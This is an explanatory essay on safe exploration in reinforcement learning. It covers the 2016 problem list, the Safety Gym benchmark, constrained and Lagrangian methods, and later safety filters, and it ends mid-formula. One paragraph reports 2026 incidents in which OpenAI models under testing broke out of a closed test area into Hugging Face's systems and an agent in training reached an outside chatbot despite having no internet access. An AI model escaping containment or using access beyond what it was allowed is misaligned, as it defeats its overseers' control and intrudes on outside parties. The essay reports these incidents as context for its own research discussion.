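# The decline of safe exploration as a named priority in AI alignment research after 2019

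## What safe exploration means and why it was on the 2016 list

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a machine that learns by trial and error from doing serious harm while it is still learning. It comes up in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Machine-learning researchers had studied the problem for years when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed it as one of five research problems for preventing AI accidents. In November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a benchmark for safe exploration. After that, safe exploration faded as a named priority in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. At least four explanations could account for this, and telling them apart requires a fairly exact definition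 of the problem.

### Why trial and error can be dangerous

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their list with a fictional robot that cleans an office. In RL terms, the robot is an agent and the office is its environment. At each step the robot takes an action, and the rule that determines its action in each situation is its policy. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, such as one point for each patch of floor that ends up clean. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is a whole run of steps such as one evening's work.

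The robot has to learn which actions earn reward by trying them, because nobody shows it the right one. If it discovers that a dry broom works tolerably well, it can go on using the broom, which RL researchers call exploitation, but then it will never learn that a mop works better. To learn that, it must sometimes explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them, even when they look worse based on its current information.

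Common exploration methods do not account for danger. Epsilon-greedy has the agent take the best action it knows most of the time and a random one with some small probability. R-max assumes that anything the agent has not yet tried will give a high reward, which leads the agent to seek it out. Suppose the cleaning robot uses epsilon-greedy and is holding a wet mop beside an electrical socket. It has ten possible actions, one of which is to push the mop into the socket, and one step in ten it picks an action at random. The chance that it randomly picks the socket on any given step is then one in a hundred, and the chance that it never does so in a thousand such steps is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

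Trial and error works well in a video game, where a bad move loses some points and the game starts again. In an office, a bad action may destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot get out of, and a robot with burnt-out circuits can't keep learning. In an August 2016 interview, published as Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Amodei gave the example of a robot helicopter that learns to fly by experimenting with its propellers. It may crash and break, and its designer then needs a new one. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) had already stated the concern more broadly, as damage to the learning system "or any other system". Its algorithm started from a mediocre but robust behaviour and improved it cautiously, and García and Fernández tried it on automatic car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management.

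Amodei and colleagues suspected that cleverer exploration could be more dangerous than random exploration. Some newer methods have an agent follow one consistent plan for a long time, and an hour spent carrying out a bad plan could do more damage than an hour of random actions. Yet a little knowledge is often enough to avoid the danger. Their example is that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of a tiger.

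### Where it stood among the five problems

The 2016 list groups accidents by where the design went wrong. In some cases, the designer chose the wrong objective. A cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its reward covers only moving a box (negative side effects), or it covers messes with something it can't see through because its reward counts visible mess (reward hacking). In other cases, the objective is right but takes too much effort to check every time. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and set aside stray phones, but it can't ask every owner about every object. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight.

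In the remaining group of problems, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift, the objective is right but the system does harm because it hasn't learned enough. A robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then uses them in an office illustrates distributional shift, since the conditions of use differ from those of training. The robot that puts its mop in an electrical socket illustrates unsafe exploration. Even if its designers set an enormous penalty for short circuits, the robot will still cause one if it has to discover the penalty by incurring it.

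Amodei and colleagues thought such problems would soon matter more because of three trends. RL was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and systems were gaining direct control over things such as industrial processes, where people might not be able to correct a mistake in time. The first trend matters most for safe exploration, which, unlike some other problems on the list, hardly makes sense outside RL. Its importance rose and fell with the expectation that powerful systems would learn by acting. That expectation was common in 2016. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called RL the most promising framework for building artificial agents at the time, and described the exploration problem as avoiding irreversibly bad outcomes.

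The list was also meant to connect two groups. Amodei told his interviewers that the existing technical work was scattered across largely unrelated papers, while writers such as Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, were discussing far-off machines that nobody could experiment on. He wanted problems that researchers could test on the systems they had. Safe exploration suited this purpose unusually well because it was arguably the most studied of the five. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described all five problems as minor at present but important for future systems.

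### The approaches proposed in 2016

Engineers already had a crude solution, which was to hand-code responses to specific dangers. For example, a robot helicopter that comes too close to the ground can switch to a fixed routine that spins its propellers to gain height. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for designers to list, so Amodei and colleagues reviewed six more general approaches.

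"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" begins with risk-sensitive criteria, which change what the agent maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected total reward, an average that can hide rare disasters. Suppose a cleaning robot has two routines. The first earns 10 points every evening. The second earns 12 points on 99 evenings out of 100 and loses 150 on the other, when water gets into a socket. The second averages 10.38 points, so an ordinary agent prefers it. An agent that maximises its worst case, must keep the probability of a very bad evening small, or pays a penalty for variance can choose the first routine instead. In 2016 nobody had yet tried these criteria with deep neural networks. The criteria also can't account for a danger missing from the robot's data, such as water in a socket, unless the robot estimates its own uncertainty, and work on such estimates for deep networks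 had only just begun.

Demonstrations can reduce or remove the need to explore. An expert cleans the office, and the robot either copies the expert's behaviour or infers from it the reward the expert was pursuing (inverse reinforcement learning). If the robot still has more to learn, it can explore within a limited distance of the demonstrated behaviour.

Simulated exploration lets an agent make its mistakes where they do no harm. The robot can flood a thousand virtual sockets, learn that sockets are dangerous, and then behave conservatively in the real office. Training in simulators was already common in 2016, especially for robots, and it has remained the default. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with RL, tells developers to train agents that operate websites on a sandboxed copy of a site, with imitation back-ends, and never on the live one. OpenAI now gives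 its most advanced models an "offline world" of saved web pages during training, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Amodei and colleagues thought some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary, however, because no simulator captures every complex situation.

Bounded exploration lets the agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm. A small drone flying high enough can try odd manoeuvres because a person or another program has time to rescue it. Defining a safe region is difficult. Some researchers use reversibility, so that the agent may visit only states from which it can return. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper behind Safety Gym, rejects this as a general definition because it forbids good irreversible actions,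 such as a cleaning robot taking out the rubbish, along with bad ones. Other researchers use a separate measure of safety and require the agent to stay within limits on it with high probability, which is close to the constrained RL that the 2019 benchmark adopted.

Trusted policy oversight requires a policy that the designers already trust and a model that predicts the results of actions. Before the agent takes an exploratory action, the system uses the model to check whether the trusted policy could recover from it. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as the trusted policy could still pull it out of the dive. If the model's prediction is wrong, recovery is no longer guaranteed.

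The last approach is for the agent to ask a human before doing anything risky. A learning agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for a human to check them all, so it has to judge which ones to ask about. It also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, which is difficult for a helicopter in mid-air.

Apart from the risk-sensitive criteria, all of these use knowledge from outside the agent's own trials, whether from an expert, a simulator, a map of safe states, a trusted program or a supervisor. The quality of that knowledge limits how safe the exploration can be. To compare methods, Amodei and colleagues suggested a suite of toy environments with conceptually different pitfalls, both physical and abstract, in which careless agents would run into harm that clever ones could foresee.

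### Harm in training, in testing and in use

In an interview published by Conn, Amodei described the danger of exploration as a system doing something harmful "while it's not fully trained". *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) located the danger in data collection, because a partially trained policy has to act to gather the experience that will improve it. On this understanding, an exploration accident is harm that a system causes while its developers are still training it, so that the results of its actions feed back into its policy. The definition covers both random trials and harmful acts that earlier rewards had already taught the system.

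The cleaning robot can wreck a socket during training, testing or use. The harm belongs to training if the results of the run will be used to adjust the robot's policy. It belongs to testing if engineers have frozen the policy and are running the robot through a fixed course to see how well it cleans. It belongs to use if a customer has bought the robot and it wrecks the socket at work. The summary at the head of *Concrete Problems* blurs these stages a little by putting both safe exploration and distributional shift under undesirable behaviour "during the learning process", although the robot that carries factory chemicals into an office may have stopped learning long before.

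Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how easy it is to confuse the stages. In July the company's models broke out of a closed test area and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September an agent that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the July models as under internal testing and the September agent as in training. Only the September case could therefore be an exploration accident, though OpenAI responded to both by tightening containment.

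Simulation also complicates the count. A virtual robot that strikes a virtual person harms nobody, so violations in a simulator indicate only how a method might behave elsewhere. They are still worth counting throughout training, because a policy can commit no violations in its final test after causing thousands of collisions during training. For that reason, Ray and colleagues recommend counting violations over all of the agent's actual experience.

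A system that keeps learning after its release is in training and in use at once. The simplest way to make exploration safe is to train in a sandbox, as *Absolutist AI* (2023) observes, but developers may want a system to keep learning in use. It then continues to take actions other than the best it knows, and some of those could be catastrophic.

### Four explanations for the decline

Researchers may have solved the problem. If so, systems should cause almost no violations during training, and developers should be using the methods that achieve this. A technique that does well in a simulator would be an advance, but the problem would still be open if no developer used it on a system able to do real harm.

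Researchers may instead have reclassified safe exploration as what the field calls a capabilities problem, one that ordinary work on competence will solve. The 2016 grouping leaves room for this view, because a robot that errs from ignorance should err less as it becomes more competent. If researchers did reclassify it, some should have said so explicitly, and work on the same problem should have continued under other names, such as containment or oversight.

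If the field had instead neglected safe exploration, attention would have moved elsewhere without anyone giving a reason why it mattered less, and developers would have no method ready when training accidents came back.

The remaining possibility is that developers were slower than expected to move training into the real world, which made safe exploration less urgent. In 2019 Ray and colleagues acknowledged that developers trained RL agents mostly or entirely in simulation, where safety was a minor concern. They called for work on safe exploration because they expected that simulators would fail to capture human behaviour and very complex systems, and that developers would have to train directly in the real world. If the slow change explains the decline, interest should follow the amount of training that touches the real world, staying low while agents learned in games and simulators and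 rising with agentic RL, in which language models learn to act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a shell.

A drop in the number of people who use the phrase fits all four explanations, so other evidence is needed to distinguish them. For example, neglect and a lapsed premise both predict quiet years followed by a revival, and either could leave the revival with no method ready. But if the premise lapsed, unlike neglect, work should have continued during the quiet years wherever agents were learning on physical machines, whatever alignment researchers were doing.

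## The 2019 benchmark: constrained reinforcement learning in Safety Gym

In late 2019 OpenAI had a team devoted to safe exploration. Achiam thanks his colleagues on it by name in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). OpenAI announced Safety Gym on 21 November 2019 and ended the announcement by inviting people who wanted to work on the problem to apply for a job. The argument that the problem was urgent depended on a forecast about where developers would train their agents.

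Ray and colleagues pointed out that most successes of RL so far had depended on simulators. Agents had reached superhuman play in games such as Go, where they could lose millions of times without harming anyone. They expected this dependence to end once developers turned to problems that nobody could simulate well. They allowed that sim-to-real transfer, in which developers train an agent in a simulator and then apply what it has learned to a physical machine, might soften the problem. They gave no date for the shift, so their argument is that the mistakes agents make while learning will start to matter if training moves out of the simulator.

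"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gave several examples of systems that could cause harm, including vehicles that might injure people, controllers that might damage a power grid, question-answering systems that might mislead someone in a medical emergency, and recommender systems that might show users extremist content. OpenAI's announcement used the simpler example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail about and hit a worker, but a barrier, or a switch that stops the arm whenever someone comes near, can prevent this. OpenAI wanted methods for systems that work in many different settings and can't always be fenced off.

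### Separating the cost from the reward

Researchers had no common way to compare such methods. Different papers used different environments and different ways of scoring, and an earlier suite of small grid worlds for testing AI safety included only one meant for safe exploration. Ray and colleagues proposed that the field standardise on constrained RL, which takes two signals from the environment instead of one. The reward measures how well the agent does its task, and the cost measures how often it does something unsafe. The problem is then

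$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r(\pi)$ is its average total reward per episode, $J_c(\pi)$ is its average total cost per episode, and $d$ is a limit that the designer chooses. The mathematics comes from Eitan Altman's work on constrained Markov decision processes in the 1990s. It allows several kinds of cost, each with its own limit, though the Safety Gym experiments combine the costs into one.

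A designer could instead subtract a penalty for unsafe acts from the reward and run ordinary RL. OpenAI illustrated the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer has to set the fine before training. If it is small compared with the fare, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. If it is very large, the car may learn nothing useful. Designers know what collision rate they would accept, but they can't work out the right fine from that rate without running the training. Constrained RL lets them specify the rate directly.

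Ray and colleagues' second objection to a fixed penalty was that, even if it eventually produces a safe policy, it does not keep the agent safe during training. They wrote that constraints resolve both problems. But the constrained formulation alone resolves only the first, as they acknowledged elsewhere in the paper, because it defines which policies are acceptable without giving the agent a way to stay within that set while learning.

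The formulation also limits the average cost per episode. In the experiments, an episode lasted 1,000 steps, each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limit was 25. An agent that took no unsafe steps in 39 episodes but was in contact with something dangerous throughout the fortieth would meet that limit exactly. Ray and colleagues noted that designers can instead constrain the probability of a very costly episode or the average cost of the worst episodes, using the risk-sensitive criteria from the 2016 list. Their own tests used the plain average.

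### Adjusting the fine during training

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem back into one that ordinary RL can handle. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, as the fixed fine does, but changes the size of the penalty as training goes on. The agent is trying to maximise

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, (J_c(\pi) - d)$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the fine per unit of cost. After each batch of experience the algorithm updates the fine. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe RL, gives the rule as

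$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(\lambda + \eta \, (J_c(\pi) - d), \; 0\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate that sets how fast the fine moves. The fine rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it is under the limit, but never goes below zero, since a negative fine would pay the agent for collisions.

Suppose that OpenAI's car works in shifts and earns 10 per trip. It completes 100 trips in a shift with 5 collisions if it drives recklessly, or 88 trips with no collisions if it drives carefully. The designer accepts an average of 1 collision per shift, the fine starts at 20 per collision, and the learning rate is 5. A reckless shift earns 1,000 in fares less 100 in fines, or 900, and a careful shift earns 880, so the car drives recklessly. The fine then rises by the learning rate times the number of collisions over the limit, 5 × (5 − 1), from 20 to 40. A reckless shift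 now earns only 800, so the car does better to drive carefully.

With no collisions, the car is under its limit, so the fine drops by 5 after every shift. After four clean shifts the fine is back at 20, reckless driving becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle starts over. Over the five shifts the car has had 5 collisions, which matches the average the designer accepted. A neural network's behaviour changes more gradually than the car's, but real training runs show the same swings. Achiam reports that costs under the Lagrangian method overshoot and oscillate, and that only the final policy of a successful run is assured of meeting the limit. He considers the plain method unsuitable when the limit marks the margin before a disaster that must not happen even once. He and his colleagues later damped the swings with a modified update.

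The method doesn't remove the need for tuning either. A designer no longer chooses the penalty but must still choose its starting value and learning rate, and results are sensitive to both, according to OmniSafe. An agent tends to earn little reward if these values are high and to break the limit if they are low. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the SafePO library, gives an example with a limit of 25, a starting penalty of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. If the agent then incurs a cost of 50 in an episode, the rule above raises the penalty to 0.876, so one bad batch can make cost weigh almost as heavily as reward.

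Ray and colleagues compared this approach with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and others had published in 2017. At each update, CPO estimates how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost, then calculates the best change that keeps the estimated cost within the limit, without carrying over a penalty from earlier updates. CPO aims to keep every policy during training nearly safe, which makes it appear better suited to safe exploration than a method designed to reach safety only at the end.

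CPO's guarantee is loose, however. Achiam's bound on how far one update can exceed the cost limit is $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ is the permitted size of the update, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, and $\epsilon$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in any situation. With typical values of 0.01 for $\delta$ and 0.99 for $\gamma$, the bound is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether CPO keeps to the limit in practice. In the 2017 experiments it kept closely to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little.

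### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym puts a simulated robot into a cluttered space, where it must reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press whichever button is lit (Button), or push a box to a series of positions (Push). The simplest robot, Point, can turn and move forwards or backwards on a flat surface. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls in each, and has to learn to walk as well as to avoid things.

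The robot should avoid the clutter. Hazards are circles on the floor that it can enter, vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that can run into it. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Each step with at least one unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0.

Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no hazards, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. With three robots and three tasks, levels 1 and 2 provide 18 environments for testing constrained RL. The nine environments at level 0 let researchers check that an agent can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a safe route and has to learn to detect hazards with its sensors and steer round them.

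Ray and colleagues used three measures. The return is the reward that the agent earns per episode, and the constraint violation is how far its cost per episode exceeds the limit. Both describe the policy when it is measured. The cost rate covers all of training, and is the agent's total cost so far divided by the number of steps it has taken. With a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a run whose average cost over all of training met the limit would have a cost rate of 0.025 or less.

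"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defended the cost rate, the average cost per step over training, because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. It acknowledged that a run with wildly varying costs can score the same as a steady one, and that averaging over a long run can hide a dangerous start. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, so even a run that hit the target exactly would contain 250,000 unsafe steps for Point or Car and 2.5 million for Doggo. These steps are harmless in a simulator, but a good score on this benchmark is still far from meeting the requirement in the paper's opening example, that a robot should never injure anyone while exploring.

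### What the agents achieved

Ray and colleagues tested two standard RL algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), both of which limit how far the policy can move in one update. They ran each in its ordinary form, which ignores costs, and again with the Lagrangian method. They also ran CPO. They trained every algorithm three times in each of the 18 environments, divided each result by the figure for ordinary PPO, so that PPO scores 1 on every measure, and averaged over the environments.

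| Algorithm | Return | Constraint violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The violation column gives each agent's cost above the limit as a fraction of PPO's. If ordinary PPO ended with a cost of 125 per episode, which is 100 over the limit, a score of 0.026 would mean a cost of about 27.6. The Lagrangian agents therefore finished very close to the limit, but they gave up between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward that PPO earned. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because PPO earned its reward partly by driving through hazards, and no agent that respects the limit could be sure of matching it. The normalised scores can't separate the reward lost to the constraint from the reward lost to weaknesses in the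 algorithms, because they don't measure how much a perfectly informed safe agent would have earned.

Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that broke the cost limit below every agent that stayed within it. CPO therefore ranked behind both Lagrangian methods despite its much higher return, because its excess cost was still more than half of PPO's. This reversed the 2017 finding, and OpenAI called the result surprising. Achiam's explanation is that CPO kept its estimate of the cost within the limit, but the estimate was wrong. The comparison did not exactly repeat the 2017 one, because the 2019 version of CPO left out a component that predicted failures in advance and added them to the cost. Ray and colleagues also warned that they had tuned each algorithm by hand and that the results might not show its best performance.

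The averages hide large differences between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return with Point, 0.374 with Car and 0.054 with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0 with Doggo, although ordinary PPO taught the same robot to walk and reach its goals. Constrained RL could teach Point to avoid hazards, but none of the constrained algorithms taught Doggo both to walk and to avoid hazards well. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by 1.065 times as much as PPO did. TRPO-Lagrangian's return also fell from 0.509 of PPO's at level 1 to 0.153 at the more dangerous level 2.

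The cost rate is the most important column for safe exploration because it includes the period in which the agents were finding out what was dangerous. It makes PPO-Lagrangian look much worse than the violation column does. At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's excess cost was under 3 per cent of PPO's, but over the whole run it still committed about a quarter as many unsafe acts per step as PPO. Even with Doggo, where it earned no reward, its cost rate was 0.218. The two columns aren't exactly comparable, since the violation column counts only the cost above the limit and the cost rate counts all of it.

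Ray and colleagues did not expect better tuning to remove that period. The algorithms they tested are model-free, which means that they don't build a model to predict the results of actions. They also don't store past experience to reuse in learning. Such an agent learns that a hazard is unsafe by entering it, and once it stops entering hazards, it gets no new evidence that they are unsafe. Ray and colleagues wrote that these agents "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", and recommended work on agents with memory or predictive models. The announcement had described the goal as a car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them, and none of the baselines could do that.

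### The objection that constraints only move the problem

Some alignment researchers doubted that constrained RL addressed the main danger, an objection that Ray and colleagues discuss in a section of their paper. On this view, advanced agents are dangerous chiefly because people specify the wrong objective, and constraints would move that problem to another function without solving it. Constrained RL still requires a reward function and usually a cost function, and a designer can get the cost function wrong too. The agent would then stay within its cost limit while doing harm that the cost function omits.

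Safety Gym's level 1 Goal environments contain a single vase, but the cost function does not count contact with it, so a robot can hit the vase and still have a perfect safety score. The omission was deliberate in the benchmark, but in a real office it could easily be an oversight, as with the vase that the cleaning robot in the 2016 list knocks over.

Much alignment research at the time tried to avoid hand-written specifications. Researchers trained systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, inferred people's goals from their actions, or penalised agents for side effects in general. Ray and colleagues argued that constraints are compatible with these approaches, because a method that learns a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function in the same way.

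"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also conjectures that a separate cost function would make learning easier. Separating what to do from what not to do gives the learner some structure to start from, so it should need less data. The prohibitions should also transfer better between tasks. A reward function for assembling widgets is of little use to a robot that assembles doodads, but a cost function that penalizes hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

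The claim of compatibility is convincing, but the paper does not test the conjecture. Every cost function in Safety Gym is hand-written, and the agents receive its output without error at every step. Ray and colleagues left learning costs from human preferences to future work. They also left an experiment directly relevant to the doodads example, which would train an agent on one task, switch it to another with the same safety requirements, and check whether it forgets how to behave safely.

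The objection and the reply also concern different problems. Even with a perfect cost function, an agent that learns by trial and error would have to discover which of its actions incur the cost, and Safety Gym measures how much harm it does in the process. Learning the objective from people does not by itself remove that harm. An agent that explores without violations is still dangerous if its cost function leaves something out. A researcher who considers wrong objectives the greater danger could therefore accept all of the paper's results and still rank safe exploration low. Alignment researchers were soon debating the benchmark's relevance in online forums.

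### What simulated robots can show

In a simulator, researchers can count mistakes they could not let a real machine make, and they can test every algorithm under the same conditions. Ray and colleagues used such a comparison to find that CPO performed worse on harder tasks than its reputation suggested. Failures in Safety Gym are more informative than successes because the environment signals every unsafe act immediately and correctly. An algorithm that can't stay within the safety limit there is unlikely to do so when the signal is late or missing.

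Success is harder to interpret, partly because the dangers are mild. A collision with a gremlin counts the same as a step into a hazard, and neither ends the episode. The robot gets another chance to learn, so the benchmark tests how well an algorithm reduces frequent small harms. The problem became urgent because of a forecast about training in which one mistake could be a catastrophe, and an algorithm that learns from its violations gets no second attempt after a catastrophe. The 2016 list also included a proposal for environments with both abstract and physical dangers. Safety Gym has only physical ones, so it doesn't cover cases like the medical questions or extremist videos that the Safety Gym paper lists as examples.

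If the forecast is right that simulators can't capture people and complex systems, a benchmark that runs in a simulator can't test how an algorithm would handle whatever the simulator leaves out.

In 2021 Achiam himself judged Safety Gym useful for testing whether a learning procedure is well designed, but "not useful for evaluating the safety" of a system intended for deployment, because its hazards are crude versions of those in robotics and don't represent other fields. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power identify the possible hazards of a particular system and set requirements for each one, and he thought that most AI safety researchers did not know these practices. As an example, he wrote that even the best constrained RL algorithm won't make a question-answering system reliable for medical advice if nobody has first assembled correct medical data and a way of measuring the system's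 answers.

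## Later experiments: did constrained methods solve the problem?

The constrained agents of 2019 learned that a hazard was unsafe by driving into it, and Ray and colleagues did not expect better tuning to change that. If someone later found a way around this, alignment researchers had good reason to turn to other problems. Researchers in robotics and control kept working on it, and by 2025 some of their agents could learn a task without violating any constraints. But those agents start with knowledge that the 2019 agents lacked, so the result applies only where someone can supply that knowledge.

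### Safer policies at the end of training

Much of the later work uses Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym that Ji and colleagues published in 2023. In the tasks chosen for *SB-TRPO* (2025), a robot incurs costs for touching hazards, knocking them out of place, leaving a safe region or, in some tasks, exceeding a speed limit.

Researchers still often judge a method by the policy it ends with. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps OpenAI's 1,000-step episodes and cost limit of 25. On the Goal and Button tasks, two earlier constrained methods, PCPO and IPO, earned high returns but never found a policy within the limit. The paper's own method kept to the limit better than competing methods and earned competitive returns, but its learned policy still often exceeded the limit.

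Setting the limit on violations close to zero can make an agent less safe. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian, one of the 2019 baselines, earned less reward and was less safe with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 25. The same comparison includes SafeDreamer, which learns a model of its environment and aims for almost no violations. SafeDreamer did not learn to steer a four-legged robot to a goal. Methods without a model did learn that task, including with Doggo, the robot on which the constrained agents of 2019 had failed.

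These are real improvements, but they concern average cost. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, concludes that neither Lagrangian methods nor CPO guarantees safety on any individual run, and that sampling errors can push even the average over the limit. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to the average itself, because it leaves room for a rare catastrophe. They require instead that

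$$\Pr[\,s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\,] = 1$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failures. An agent that meets this condition never fails, in training or afterwards.

### Staying safe while learning

Oh and colleagues enforce the condition with a safety filter, a program that sits between the agent and the robot. The filter uses the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. For example, a car one metre from a wall is in that set only if it is moving slowly enough to stop in time. The filter lets an action through unchanged if the action keeps the robot in the set, and otherwise substitutes a safe one.

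Oh and colleagues prove that, contrary to what many researchers expected, such interference need not hold back learning if the filter is perfect, meaning that it intervenes only when it has to. The filter is part of the environment from the agent's perspective, so a learning algorithm that would converge without the filter will also converge with it. A perfect filter also doesn't block anything that an always-safe policy would do, so the agent can still reach the best return that safety allows.

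The exact method for computing a perfect filter fails beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the robots in Safety-Gymnasium have more than 40 dimensions of sensor readings. Oh and colleagues therefore trained neural networks in a simulator to approximate a perfect filter, and tried two versions. The first uses a network's estimate of whether the current state is safe. The second simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and permits the action only if the car stops in time.

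They trained the Car robot on two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling fast inside a walled square, with five random seeds each. The agent committed no violations during training with the second filter, and some with the first, though fewer than either unfiltered baseline. The agent trained with CPO, the constrained method, committed the most violations on the goal task. The filtered agents matched or beat both baselines' returns, and on the circling task the agent with the stopping check earned clearly more than the rest.

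By the standards of the 2019 benchmark, this result is about as good as possible, but the count covers only the agent's training. It leaves out the crashes that happened earlier in a simulator, while the filter was learning what was dangerous. The walls and pillars also stayed in fixed positions, whereas Safety Gym rearranged its hazards for every episode. Finally, the guarantee depends on the vehicle being safe once it has stopped, which is true of a car but not of a helicopter in flight.

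Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy instead. Their method, SOOPER, needs a policy that is already safe but not very good, which designers can obtain from a rough simulator or from old recordings. It also needs a model of the environment that estimates its own uncertainty. At each step the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the agent takes its proposed action and the cautious policy then takes over. The agent may act only while

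$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t \, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $Q$ is the pessimistic estimate, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ is the budget. Ignoring discounting, an agent with a budget of 25 that has used 10 may go ahead if the estimate is 14, but must hand over to the cautious policy if it is 16.

The agent does its risky exploration inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. This teaches the agent to find routes that are better than the cautious policy's and don't require its intervention. The agent also gets a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, so each real episode improves the model and widens the range of actions that the check allows. The design closely resembles the trusted policy oversight that Amodei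 and colleagues proposed in 2016.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method SOOPER keeps the expected cost within its limit in every episode of learning. In their experiments on Safety Gym and other simulated tasks, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing a new action 60 times a second. Over five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit and by the end earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy it started with.

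This is the strongest evidence that safe exploration can work outside a simulator, because it includes a test on a real car. The guarantee still concerns expected cost, however, and Wendl and colleagues estimated costs in their experiments from batches of 128 episodes, so the average could hide a single bad episode. They leave limits on particular dangerous states to future work, along with learning without resets, where an agent has to continue after any damage it causes.

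Other methods move all of the trial and error into a learned simulator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an ordinary RL agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, which counts as unsafe, before it mastered its task. The agents trained in the simulator spent none, because they never acted in the real environment while learning. But someone has to gather the data for such a simulator, and it can only predict dangers that the data reveals. Learning to recognise those dangers can be slow. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cost model recognised only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states in a maze after 30,000 warm-up steps, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become reliable.

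A shield, which blocks unsafe actions using a simplified map of the environment, depends on prior knowledge in the same way. *Physical AI* notes that a shield's guarantees are only as good as its map, and that an accurate map is hard to make for a robot hand that pushes and grips things.

### When a mistake is permanent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to an agent without such help in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Much RL theory excludes this case by assuming ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake.

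Cohen and colleagues studied agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, it requires that in every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \bigl[ V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \bigr] = 0$$

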